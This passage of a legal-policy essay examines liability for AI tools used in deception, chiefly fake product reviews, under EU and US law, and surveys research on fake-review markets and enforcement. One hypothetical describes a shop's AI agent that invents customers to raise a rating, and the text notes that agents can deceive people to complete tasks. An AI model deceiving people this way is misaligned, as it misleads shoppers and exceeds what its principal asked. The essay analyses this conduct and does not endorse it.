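Courts have long been unwilling to treat bad information as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. A US appeals court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It suggested that software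 that fails to do what it was designed for might be similar to the charts.

The EU's Court of Justice reached much the same result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

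The EU's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, goes further by expressly covering software and AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable without proof of fault for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. If an AI model is a defective component of somebody else's product, both the model's developer and the company that sold the product can be liable.

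The directive also makes these claims easier to prove. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. When the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. That would considerably help a person trying to show why a model gave a particular answer.

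The horseradish problem partly remains, because the directive's preamble still says that information is not a product. A developer could argue that its software worked normally and merely displayed bad information. The better argument seems to be that a chatbot's purpose is to generate answers, so dangerous answers can be a defect in how the software performs. But the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not compensate the shopper who wasted $30 or a passenger in Moffatt's position.

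A second EU law might have filled part of that gap. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's failure to meet its duties had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it expected no agreement, and withdrew it that October. Claims for carelessness therefore still depend on the laws of the 27 member states.

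### Duties to disclose that AI is involved

Lawmakers can also require disclosure without waiting for a sale, an intent to deceive or an injury. The main example is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and places separate duties on developers and deployers:

- A chatbot must be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- A system that generates text, images, sound or video must mark its output in a form that software can detect.
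- A company that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
- A company that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed amendments that gave developers of systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to add the detectable marks. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

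These duties are wider than consumer law because they can apply to political articles as well as advertisements. They would also help in the supplement example, since if the writing tool marked its output, the marketplace could check reviews for the mark and might catch all 500 before any shopper read them. But rewording a text can remove such a mark, and a government that publishes articles under the names of invented journalists is unlikely to label them. Even when everyone complies, a label shows only that AI wrote the text, not whether the claims are true or who paid for them.

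California has taken a narrower approach. Since July 2019 it has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote in an election. That law reaches beyond commerce, but it requires intent and does not mention comments to a government agency. Since January 2026 another California law, SB 243, has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user might think they are human. It lets injured users sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The software maintainer in the AISI incident could not have sued under it, because an agent built to solve hacking challenges is not a companion chatbot.

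## How much a supplier must know to be liable

Almost any company that sells an AI writing tool knows some of its customers will cheat. The commissioners who argued over Rytr, and the groups now arguing over scam advertisements, mostly disagree about how much more a company must know before it shares liability for what a customer does. American law offers five standards, listed here from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

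| Standard | What the FTC or other claimant must prove | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable harm | The supplier's own practice predictably led to the injury | Unfairness under Section 5 |
| Should have known | A reasonably careful supplier would have found out | The Consumer Review Rule, for businesses that buy reviews |
| Reason to know | The supplier already had facts that pointed to the fraud | Deception under Section 5, through means and instrumentalities |
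| Knows or consciously avoids knowing | The supplier knew, or suspected and chose not to find out | The Telemarketing Sales Rule |
| Intent | The supplier meant customers to use its product for the wrong | Copyright and anti-terrorism law |

Intent comes from outside consumer protection law, so it is only an analogy. The Telemarketing Sales Rule is consumer protection law, but it covers only telephone sales, so it is also only an analogy for online reviews.

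### Foreseeable harm and the cheque website

The leading case on foreseeable harm is the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010). Between 2000 and 2006, Neovi ran Qchex.com, a website that created and sent cheques for its users. A user registered with a name and an email address, then entered bank account details, a payee and an amount. Qchex then produced a cheque that banks would accept without a signature. The payee could print it from an email, or staff at a related company would print and post it.

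For most of that time Qchex did not check that the account belonged to the user, even though anyone who receives a cheque can see the sender's account details. It eventually froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Users had drawn nearly 155,000 cheques on those accounts, worth over $402 million, which was more than half the value of all cheques drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC itself. One man who had won a woman's trust online arranged for her to receive a $4,000 Qchex cheque as a gift. When she said it was too generous, he suggested that she keep $1,000 and wire the rest to a friend in Nigeria. The cheque was worthless, and she had to cover the $3,000.

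Qchex did have safeguards. It blocked internet addresses linked to fraud and printed a warning on its cheques. Its Qchex Monitor system could show staff when somebody was sending many large cheques, but they made little use of it. In 2005 the company began depositing a few cents in a new user's bank account and asking the user to report the amount, which only somebody with access to the account could do. This check was sensible, but it did not cover emailed cheques or existing users, and it ended in April 2006 when a payment processor withdrew.

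Qchex argued that only its users created cheques, since the site did nothing until they entered information. The court replied that, by this reasoning, a publisher does not create books because an author has to write them first. It held that a company can commit an unfair practice by contributing to someone else's fraud if the injury is a "predictable consequence" of its actions, and that the FTC does not have to prove actual knowledge. The site also offered honest users little benefit, since large banks provided the same service more cheaply and securely. The court upheld an order requiring Qchex to surrender $535,358 in revenue and stop creating cheques unless it verified the accounts. Since *AMG*, the FTC can no longer obtain such money by the same legal route.

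The court held Qchex liable for its own practice of sending out unverified cheques, which it found had harmed consumers, and said explicitly that it was not holding the company liable for aiding and abetting. This distinction helps the FTC avoid the argument that Section 5 does not cover assistance. But it is easier to draw when a company sends the cheque itself than when it gives a draft review to a user who decides whether to publish it.

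*Neovi* is also a weaker authority for liability without knowledge than its wording suggests. Qchex had received hundreds of letters and thousands of calls about fraud, and its president testified that the company had expected fraudulent use from the beginning. In a short ruling about the payment processor InterBill, the Ninth Circuit (2010) repeated that a practice can be unfair even if the company does not know it causes harm. But the trial court had found that InterBill knew, or consciously avoided knowing, that it was taking money from bank accounts without permission. Neither decision shows how a court would treat a supplier that had received no warning.

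### Should have known and reason to know

The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, distinguishes "reason to know" from "should have known". A company has reason to know something if it already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. A company should have known something if a careful company in its position would have found out, which implies a duty to look. Lawyers often treat the two phrases as equivalent, and they lead to the same result for a business that buys 500 glowing reviews.

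If the supplement company emails the maker of its writing tool to ask for 500 reviews from invented customers, the maker has reason to know about the fraud. If the only evidence is in usage records that nobody has opened, the FTC would do better to argue that the maker should have known, and would have to explain why the maker had a duty to check those records.

The FTC has worded the knowledge standard in two ways. When it explained the Telemarketing Sales Rule in the Federal Register in 1995, it called "knows or should know" the appropriate standard for Section 5 claims against third parties. In its 2024 *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, it chose "knowledge or reason to know" for companies that supply impersonators.

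The 2024 wording was a compromise. The FTC's earlier draft had not mentioned knowledge, and most of the 22 comments on the point asked for changes. The Consumer Technology Association wanted the FTC to have to prove knowledge or conscious avoidance. A cable industry group wanted liability to require actual knowledge and to cover only goods that were deceptive in themselves. The FTC replied that its wording followed existing case law, including the Shell decision.

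Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the proposal would apply to a developer of an "AI software tool" who met the knowledge test, according to *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation-Fraud Rulemaking* (2024). The law firm WilmerHale warned in *FTC Proposes Rule to Make Impersonating Government Entities and Businesses Unlawful* (2024) that if the FTC read the clause as broadly as it had read its telemarketing rule, AI companies might have to pay for their users' fraud. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the clause for now. Tool providers' liability therefore still depends on the older cases and on the 2025 Rytr order, which accepted that constructive knowledge can be enough.

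### Conscious avoidance in telemarketing

The Telemarketing Sales Rule (eCFR) bars anyone from giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer if they know, or consciously avoid knowing, that it is violating the rule's main prohibitions. The FTC's examples include writing sales scripts and supplying lists of people whom earlier telemarketers have cheated. Of these, sales scripts are probably the closest to AI-generated text.

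The FTC had first proposed "knows or should know". Consumer groups and law enforcement agencies wanted to keep that standard because carelessness is easier to prove than deliberate ignorance. According to the Federal Register, the FTC decided that the stricter standard was right where a person would have to pay redress or penalties for somebody else's wrongdoing. It kept the looser standard for Section 5, under which the usual result is an order to stop.

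That division seems sensible because an order telling a careless supplier to change its product does limited damage if the FTC has misjudged what the company knew, while a penalty of several million dollars could close the business. But the FTC cannot simply extend the telemarketing rule's ban on assistance to cover reviews, because Congress expressly authorised that ban for telemarketing and Section 5 contains no equivalent wording.

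Conscious avoidance requires more than failing to ask. The Supreme Court defined a similar idea, wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which the defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability of wrongdoing and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The FTC describes its telemarketing standard less strictly, as covering facts that support an inference of deliberate ignorance. A court might therefore accept weaker evidence in a telemarketing case than in a patent case.

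### Intent, from Grokster to Cox

*Grokster* is the best-known example of liability based on intent. The Supreme Court relied on three kinds of evidence that two file-sharing companies wanted people to infringe copyright. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service that had shut down after a copyright case. They had not tried to filter out infringing files, and they earned more from advertising the more people used their software. The Court added that the lack of filtering would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

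In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under an anti-terrorism statute for aiding and abetting the attack. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services and had not done enough to remove it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The less a defendant helped, the more it must have known. The Court found no general duty on a communications service to cut off customers after discovering that they are using it for crime.

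The Court contrasted the platforms with Linda Hamilton, who kept the books and handled payments for goods her partner stole. That help made her liable when her partner killed a man during a burglary, even though she knew nothing about the killing. A tool provider that sold everyone the same subscription would be more like Twitter, but one that advised a customer on how to make 500 fake reviews look independent would be more like Hamilton.

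The most recent decision is *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, over 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Ochoa recounts that Cox allowed subscribers up to 13 strikes and disconnected only 32 subscribers for repeated infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, though an appeals court later ordered a new trial on the amount.

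The Supreme Court reversed the finding that Cox was liable 9–0 on March 25, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The majority held that a service provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it continues to serve particular subscribers it knows are infringing. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have kept a wider rule against aiding and abetting, but thought Cox had not intended to help anyone infringe.

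*Cox* could help AI companies outside copyright if judges extend its reasoning to consumer protection law. The majority was reluctant to expand liability for other people's infringement because the Copyright Act does not expressly provide for it. A tool provider could argue that Section 5 does not expressly provide for liability for other people's deception either. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* mentions generative AI services among those the decision may affect.

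The FTC would reply that it does not need to borrow a rule about secondary liability, because *Neovi* and the means and instrumentalities cases concern the supplier's own violation. I think that reply is consistent with *Cox*, which left the ban on direct infringement unchanged. The remedies also differ. Cox faced a billion-dollar award, which was a strong reason to require intent, whereas a first violation of Section 5 normally leads only to an order. The comparison with *Cox* is more persuasive when the FTC seeks money or when the supplier only kept an account open.

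### Four products under the five standards

The choice of standard matters much more for some products than for others. The table below applies each standard as if it governed fake reviews, and compares four companies:

- The first sells a general AI assistant.
- The second sells a dedicated review generator that invents details, as Rytr's did.
- The third runs hundreds of fake personas that post praise for paying clients.
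- The fourth sells shops an AI agent, which a shop owner has told only to raise the shop's rating, and which invents customers to do it.

In each case, shoppers have read the resulting fakes. The assistant, generator and agent companies keep usage logs but have not examined them, and nobody has complained.

| Standard | General assistant | Review generator | Fake personas | Rating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
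| Foreseeable harm | Probably not liable | Probably liable | Liable | Probably liable |
| Should have known | Probably not liable | Probably liable | Liable | Probably liable |
| Reason to know | Not liable | Uncertain | Liable | Probably not liable |
| Knows or consciously avoids knowing | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Intent | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable | Not liable |

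A company that runs fake personas would be liable under any knowledge standard, because it operates the accounts and knows that the people do not exist. The service also has almost no honest use, so it would count as tailored to deception even under *Cox*.

A company that offers a general AI assistant can foresee some misuse, but the benefits to honest users are large and a few fake reviews are hard to find among millions of conversations. If a customer tells the company about a plan to invent reviewers, however, the company has actual knowledge and would probably be liable under every standard except intent. Under *Cox*, continuing to serve a customer it knew was cheating would still not make it liable. This is the widest practical gap between the consumer protection cases and the copyright ones, since Waltham was liable for much the same inaction.

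A company that sells a review generator probably fails the "should have known" test, because a careful company would expect some customers to post reviews containing invented details and would check its heaviest users. "Reason to know" is harder to apply, because a court would have to decide whether unread data on the company's servers counts as information it already has. Conscious avoidance requires evidence that somebody suspected fraud and chose not to look. Under the intent standard, the generator's honest uses would probably protect the company unless it had advertised the product for writing fake reviews.

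**Rating agent.** Knowledge standards are meant for cases where the supplier might learn of a customer's fraud, but this shop owner may have had no dishonest plan. The FTC would have to ask what the supplier knew about its own software. An agent can deceive people as a way of completing a task, so a careful supplier would test for this before selling the agent and might forbid it to write reviews. A supplier that never ran the test should perhaps have known about the problem but had no specific reason to know. The FTC might avoid the issue by using the Consumer Review Rule's ban on creating fake reviews, which does not require knowledge.

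### Usage logs and the incentive not to look

Unlike a pencil maker, a company that runs an AI tool on its own servers can count how many reviews each account generates, as Rytr could, and can often read them. If liability depends on what the company knows, it has an incentive not to check.

Suppose two companies sell the same review generator. One checks its busiest accounts every month, finds 20 that look suspicious, closes 15 and wrongly clears the other five. The second never checks. If liability depends on actual knowledge, the first company has created evidence against itself, while the second can truthfully say it knew nothing. A cautious lawyer might advise the first company to stop checking. Prodigy faced much the same problem over moderation before Section 230.

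A company has the strongest incentive not to check whether its AI system deceives people when liability depends on what the company actually knew. Under a "should have known" standard, ignorance offers little protection, so companies do better by checking. Under an intent standard, a company has little reason to fear checking, but no legal reason to act on what it finds.

Some companies look for misuse anyway. OpenAI used its own records to identify the Russian and Iranian propaganda accounts. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that groups conversations by topic without staff reading each one, and reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts generating spam to influence search results. Large developers have reason to look because they have reputations to protect and spammers use up their computing power. A small company charging $9 a month has less reason to spend money investigating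 its best customers.

Conscious avoidance covers the worst cases, such as when an engineer reports that an account is producing thousands of fake reviews and a manager orders the staff to stop checking. The company cannot then rely on its ignorance. But the standard does not cover a company that never built a monitoring system and never suspected anything in particular. *Neovi* goes further, because the court treated the neglected Qchex Monitor as a sign that the company had not seriously tried to prevent fraud.

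### Notices and safe harbours

Another approach is to require a supplier to act once somebody tells it about a specific abuse. The FTC says a trademark law firm suggested such a procedure during the impersonation rulemaking. Copyright law already has one for companies that host or link to files. They are protected from liability if they respond promptly to notices of infringement and meet other conditions, but they do not have to search for infringement themselves.

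Notices would work less well for writing tools. The record companies could trace illegal sharing to Cox because they could see subscribers' internet addresses. A shopper who suspects a fake review usually doesn't know which tool wrote it. The marketplace could send the text to several AI companies and ask them to search their logs, but that works only if the companies kept the text and their customer did not rewrite it. A business could also send false notices to get an honest competitor's account closed, so a notice should have to include the published review and some evidence that it is fake.

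The law could also offer a safe harbour, as the Telemarketing Sales Rule does for accidental calls to people who have asked not to receive them. The conditions listed in the eCFR include written procedures, staff training, monitoring and a copy of the national do-not-call list no more than 31 days old. A regulator can check these without proving what anybody knew. A safe harbour for review generators could require limits on volume, regular checks of the busiest accounts and a record of what the company did about them.

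This would largely remove the penalty for checking, because a company that checked in good faith but missed five accounts would keep its protection. However, companies might comply only on paper. Cox had a policy on repeat infringers, but an appeals court held in an earlier case that Cox had not reasonably implemented it and so could not use the copyright safe harbour.

A company has little reason to meet a safe harbour's conditions if it would not be liable anyway. Cox won in the end without the safe harbour, and Justice Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". A safe harbour for AI tools would therefore need to be paired with a fairly demanding standard of liability, such as "should have known".

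The White House has proposed broader protection. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, its 2026 framework for AI legislation would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models, while preserving general consumer protection and fraud laws. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this potential shield to the one for gun manufacturers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* reported in March 2026 that a lack of consensus could cause the effort to fail.

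It is unclear how the two parts of the proposal would fit together. A state that sued the developer of a review generator under its ordinary deception law would be applying a general law, but also penalising the developer partly for what customers did. The state would probably argue, as in *Neovi*, that the case concerned the developer's own practice. Unlike a safe harbour, the proposed shield does not appear to require precautions in return.

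### Privacy and the cost of monitoring

Any duty to monitor would reduce honest users' privacy. The same person may ask an AI assistant about a divorce, an illness and a product review, and a company looking for fake reviews may have to process all three conversations. Many business customers also want their text deleted quickly for legitimate reasons. A court should not treat a short retention period as conscious avoidance without evidence that the company adopted it to hide abuse.

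Automated checks reduce the amount that staff have to read, but they also make mistakes. Suppose a million people ask an assistant for help with reviews in a month, and 1,000 of them are producing fakes in bulk. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would identify:

1,000 × 95% = 950 cheats

999,000 × 1% = 9,990 honest users

More than ten honest people would come under suspicion for every cheat. Closing every flagged account would do a great deal of harm, and investigating each one would require staff to read private text from thousands of innocent customers.

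The supplier of a dedicated review generator can monitor for misuse more easily. It can count how many reviews each account generates without reading them, then examine only the extreme cases. Few honest users need 1,000 reviews in a month. This is a good reason to expect more monitoring from suppliers of specialised tools than from suppliers of general assistants, even if the law uses the same wording for both.

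### Developers who cannot see how people use their models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer receives no usage logs, cannot close a user's account and cannot recall the copies. It therefore could not meet a duty to monitor customers, and a notice about a fake review would arrive too late for it to act against that user.

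Ochoa criticises the *Cox* majority for overlooking the distinction between products and services. Once Sony had sold a video recorder, it had no further involvement with the buyer, and it could not tell which buyers would infringe copyright. Cox, by contrast, had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could have ended it. On that view, an open-weight developer resembles Sony, and a company that runs an assistant on its own servers resembles Cox.

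Courts and the FTC can still judge what an open-weight developer did before releasing the model. Under the "should have known" standard, the FTC could ask what reasonable testing would have shown and whether the developer ignored it. Knowing that somebody will misuse the model should not be enough, since somebody will misuse any capable model. But a developer that trained a model specifically to write fake reviews, and advertised them as undetectable, could be liable even under the intent standard. The *Grokster* companies also could not control their software after distributing it, and that did not protect them from liability.

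A fair objection to monitoring by hosted services is that cheats will move to open-weight models. Writing a convincing review does not require an advanced model, as Max Weiss's fake Medicaid comments suggested in 2019. Still, many cheats will use whatever is cheapest and easiest, and running a model privately takes some effort. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can also keep logs and close accounts, so a knowledge standard should treat them like any other company that runs an AI service, whoever developed the model.

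## Whether enforcement reduces fake endorsements

Every standard of liability rests on the assumption that businesses will change their behavior to avoid liability. Although regulators have pursued fake reviews for more than a decade, there is very little evidence about whether enforcement reduces them. Researchers know a fair amount about how the trade operates and what happens when a platform intervenes, but almost nothing about what happens after a regulator fines a seller.

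### How sellers buy reviews

Fake reviews are hard to identify, so Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the reviews that Yelp's software hides as suspicious as a proxy for fraud. They collected more than 316,000 reviews of Boston restaurants, according to MarTech's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts*, and Yelp had hidden about 16 per cent of them. Hidden reviews were more common for independent restaurants, and for those with low ratings or close competitors. The method depends on a secret filter that must sometimes hide honest reviews and miss fake ones.

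*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studies about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were buying reviews. Research assistants identified the products between October 2019 and June 2020 by joining private Facebook groups where sellers looked for reviewers. On an average day they could find 23 such groups, with about 16,000 members each. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. About 15 per cent of the products also came with a small commission. Sellers told reviewers to wait ten days and add photographs. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase".

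After sellers began recruiting people to write fake reviews, their products received about twice as many reviews per week, and the average rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by the same researchers, reports that ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 in the eight weeks after sellers stopped buying reviews, mainly because more customers gave one star. This suggests that most of the products were poor, and that sellers were not just helping good new products get started.

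A fake review bought in this way costs the seller the product itself, plus sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. He and colleagues worked out how many extra sales a seller needs to cover that cost. With Amazon's commission at 8 per cent and no payment to the reviewer beyond the refund, the formula is:

extra sales needed = (1.175 − margin) ÷ (margin − 0.08)

The margin is the share of the price left after production costs. A product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make has a margin of 0.4, so one fake review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price, which probably include many supplements.

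### What fake reviews cost shoppers

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) measured the harm from fake reviews in an experiment. According to the 2022 draft, 10,000 people in the UK each chose one of five products, including one inferior and one superior, on a site resembling Amazon. Fake reviews made people more likely to choose a worse product, at an estimated cost of 12 cents per dollar spent.

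*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) models the Amazon marketplace with and without fake reviews and estimates a much smaller loss, averaging about 24 cents a purchase, or 1 per cent of the median price. The model includes price changes, which the experiment did not measure. When some sellers cheat, honest ones cut their prices slightly to compete, which benefits shoppers who still buy from them. Individual losses vary widely, and a shopper who spends $30 on a useless sleep supplement loses far more than 24 cents.

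### Whether anyone can recognise an AI-written review

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 people in the UK 50 product reviews, half from Amazon customers and half generated by OpenAI's o1 model. They had instructed the model to include slang, uneven sentences and the occasional spelling mistake. Participants judged 50.8 per cent of the reviews correctly, no better than chance, and recognised only 35.8 per cent of the fakes. Seven AI models given the same task did worse, recognising about 9 per cent of the fakes, because they classified nearly every review as real.

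These were general chatbots from early 2025, and software trained specifically to detect fakes might do better. Platforms can also use patterns that neither a shopper nor a chatbot can see by reading one paragraph. Trustpilot, a review site, says its systems look for signs such as unusual or coordinated activity, and that automated detection finds about 82 per cent of the fake reviews it removes. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems now need reliable proof of purchase, which would certainly help against invented customers, although the Facebook reviewers had such proof.

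Teaching shoppers to be careful may be less useful than it was. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, an educational warning reduced the harm by 44 per cent. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, concludes that awareness campaigns have little effect on fake reviews. Both could be right, because a warning can make people rely less on ratings in general without helping them identify the fake ones. Gandhi and colleagues found that shoppers were poor at telling which products had bought reviews, and better-written fakes will not make that easier.

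### How many reviews AI writes

Nobody appears to have published a reliable current estimate of the share of reviews that AI writes. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) instead examines how reviews changed around ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price. It uses 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 and looks at the week before and the week after each date. It compares reviews linked to a confirmed transaction with unverified ones, which are easier to fake.

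After these dates, the share of unverified reviews giving one star rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share giving five stars fell by 0.46. New models, rather than price cuts, accounted for the change. Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that businesses used AI to attack competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot may have been better at removing fake praise before they could count it.

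The explanation is plausible but unproven, since an angry real customer might also use a new chatbot to write a complaint. Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to be more alike, but found no significant change in similarity. Still, attacks on rivals would make sense on a site that accepts unverified reviews. On Amazon, a seller who wants to post a verified one-star review of a competitor's product must buy it from the competitor. Where reviews are unverified, the attack costs almost nothing. Meng and colleagues also found that people were worse at recognising fake reviews with low ratings than those with high ones.

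Estimates of fake reviews of all kinds vary enormously, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Products viewed on Amazon that have any inauthentic reviews | Amazon |
| About 6% | Reviews that Trustpilot removes as fake | Trustpilot |
| Up to 9% | Reviews that Yelp and TripAdvisor remove as fraudulent or not credible | The platforms |
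| At least 10% | Product reviews on third-party shopping sites | UK government, 2023 |
| About 30% | Online reviews in general | Industry estimates |

Retail Gazette's *Amazon ramps up legal action to protect UK shoppers from fake reviews* quotes the claim on which the first row is based, that "well over 99%" of products viewed have only authentic reviews. Amazon counts any fake its systems miss as authentic. Removal rates do not show whether enforcement works either. If Trustpilot removed 8 per cent of reviews next year, the cause could be more fraud or better software.

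### After a seller pays a penalty

There appears to be no published study of whether fines for fake reviews deter the sellers who are fined or their competitors. The closest evidence concerns a different offence. In December 2016 the United States enacted the Consumer Review Fairness Act to stop businesses from using legal threats to suppress bad reviews. *Can Regulation Restore Authenticity?* uses TripAdvisor data to show that reviews of American hotels then became longer and more negative. The change was greatest among hotels with weaker reputations or stronger competition, which had the most reason to silence guests.

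That is encouraging because it shows that a law on reviews can change what shoppers read. But a hotel that threatens its guests has to reveal itself to them and has a fixed location, whereas sellers who buy fake reviews can hide, and many are abroad. He and colleagues found trademark records for about 70 per cent of the products in their sample, and 84 per cent of those belonged to sellers in China.

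The timing of their study is also discouraging. In February 2019 the FTC brought its first case over paid reviews on Amazon, against a company selling a weight-loss supplement. Eight months later, research assistants could still find groups of fake reviewers by typing "Amazon Review" into Facebook's search box. The case did not deter sellers from using fake reviews altogether, though there might have been more groups without it.

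### Amazon's lawsuits against brokers

Amazon has sued the people who arrange fake reviews since at least October 2015, when Fortune reported on a suit against people charging $5 a review. The company publicises the results of these suits, which sound impressive:

- In May 2022, Amazon said that three brokers it had sued had stopped targeting its customers, and that nearly 350,000 people willing to write fake reviews had used their websites (ChannelX, 2022).
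- In October 2022, it announced twelve more legal actions against the operators of over 11,000 websites and social media groups, as reported in *Amazon targets fake review brokers in Europe*.
- In August 2025, its law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), reported that a judge in Washington state had ordered the transfer of more than 75 brokers' domains to Amazon, its largest such seizure.
- In June 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine reported a win in the first suit that Amazon brought jointly with the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that rates businesses. The defendant lost its domains and had to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees.

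These figures come from Amazon and its lawyers. They measure the size of the operations that Amazon acted against, not how many fake reviews shoppers saw afterwards. The 350,000 reviewers could have joined another broker the same week. On Facebook, He and colleagues saw this happen when the site periodically deleted groups that then quickly reappeared.

EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Claimed to Shut Down Fake Review Brokers But They Didn’t* describes how a blogger who writes for Amazon sellers ordered from a broker after Amazon had announced the largest of these victories. A fake five-star review then appeared on the product's page. This is only one anecdote, but brokers charged about $5 a review plus the cost of the product, much the same fee as Fortune had reported ten years earlier. If lawsuits had made fake reviews scarce or risky to supply, the price should have risen. However, the two services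 may not be strictly comparable, and brokers' prices vary widely. City AM's *Amazon launches legal action against ‘fake review brokers’* gives a range of $50 to $6,999 for a package.

Osborne gives a similar account of the trade in October 2026. Brokers still recruit openly through Facebook and specialised websites, some use bots, and they have kept pace with better detection. Osborne wants regulators to make social media companies block more search terms and vet advertisers more carefully, and to make review sites punish cheats. Given how easily He and colleagues found the groups, blocking search terms would at least take little effort to try.

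### Fast deletion and public warnings

The evidence on enforcement by platforms is much better. In mid-March 2020 Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had just bought reviews got little or no benefit from them, so He and colleagues used these sellers as a comparison group. They estimated that fake reviews improved the other sellers' sales rank by about 16 per cent. The purge also shows that a platform can remove most of the benefit of buying fake reviews if it deletes them quickly enough.

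Amazon was usually much slower. It eventually deleted about half of the reviews on the sampled products, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time the rise in ratings had long faded. A platform could therefore truthfully report removing half of these products' reviews even if nearly all of them had already had their intended effect.

When Yelp catches a business paying for reviews or receiving suspicious ones, it warns the public with an alert on the business's page for about 90 days. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, 2026) compared 4,963 businesses that had received alerts between 2012 and 2023 with about 150,000 others. The alerted businesses' ratings rose gradually over nearly four years before the alert, to a peak of 0.317 stars above the expected level. They fell back to that level in the quarter of the alert and showed no significant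 rise over the next three years.

The study of Yelp's alerts provides the best before-and-after evidence on any method of enforcement, but Yelp did not choose the businesses at random. It may have issued alerts when ratings were unusually high, in which case they might have fallen somewhat anyway. The businesses could also have moved their fake reviews to Google, which the study would not have shown. Among businesses flagged for suspicious activity rather than for paying for reviews, ratings were slightly but significantly higher again by the end of the period. Still, ratings had risen steadily for years before they suddenly fell, which is hard to attribute to chance.

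Watson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 303 people looked at a Yelp page for a café. Those who saw an alert were less inclined to visit the café but thought better of Yelp. It is therefore odd that more platforms do not publish warnings, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest a reason. In their 2024 draft, they concluded that Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating fake reviews, and would lose more if it did so quietly, because shoppers would not know they could trust the ratings. In the 2025 version, they conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but that its incentive to police them still has important limits.

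No study seems to have tested whether Google's and Amazon's undertakings to the CMA have reduced fake reviews. Google's promised warnings resemble Yelp's alerts, which is some reason for optimism. The British government could learn more by using the same method to repeat the survey behind its one-in-ten estimate.

### How likely a penalty has to be

Suppose the supplement company expects its 500 fake reviews to bring in an extra $200,000 in profit. If it cares only about money, it will go ahead unless the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it comes to more than $200,000. The chance needed to deter it is therefore:

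chance needed = gain ÷ penalty

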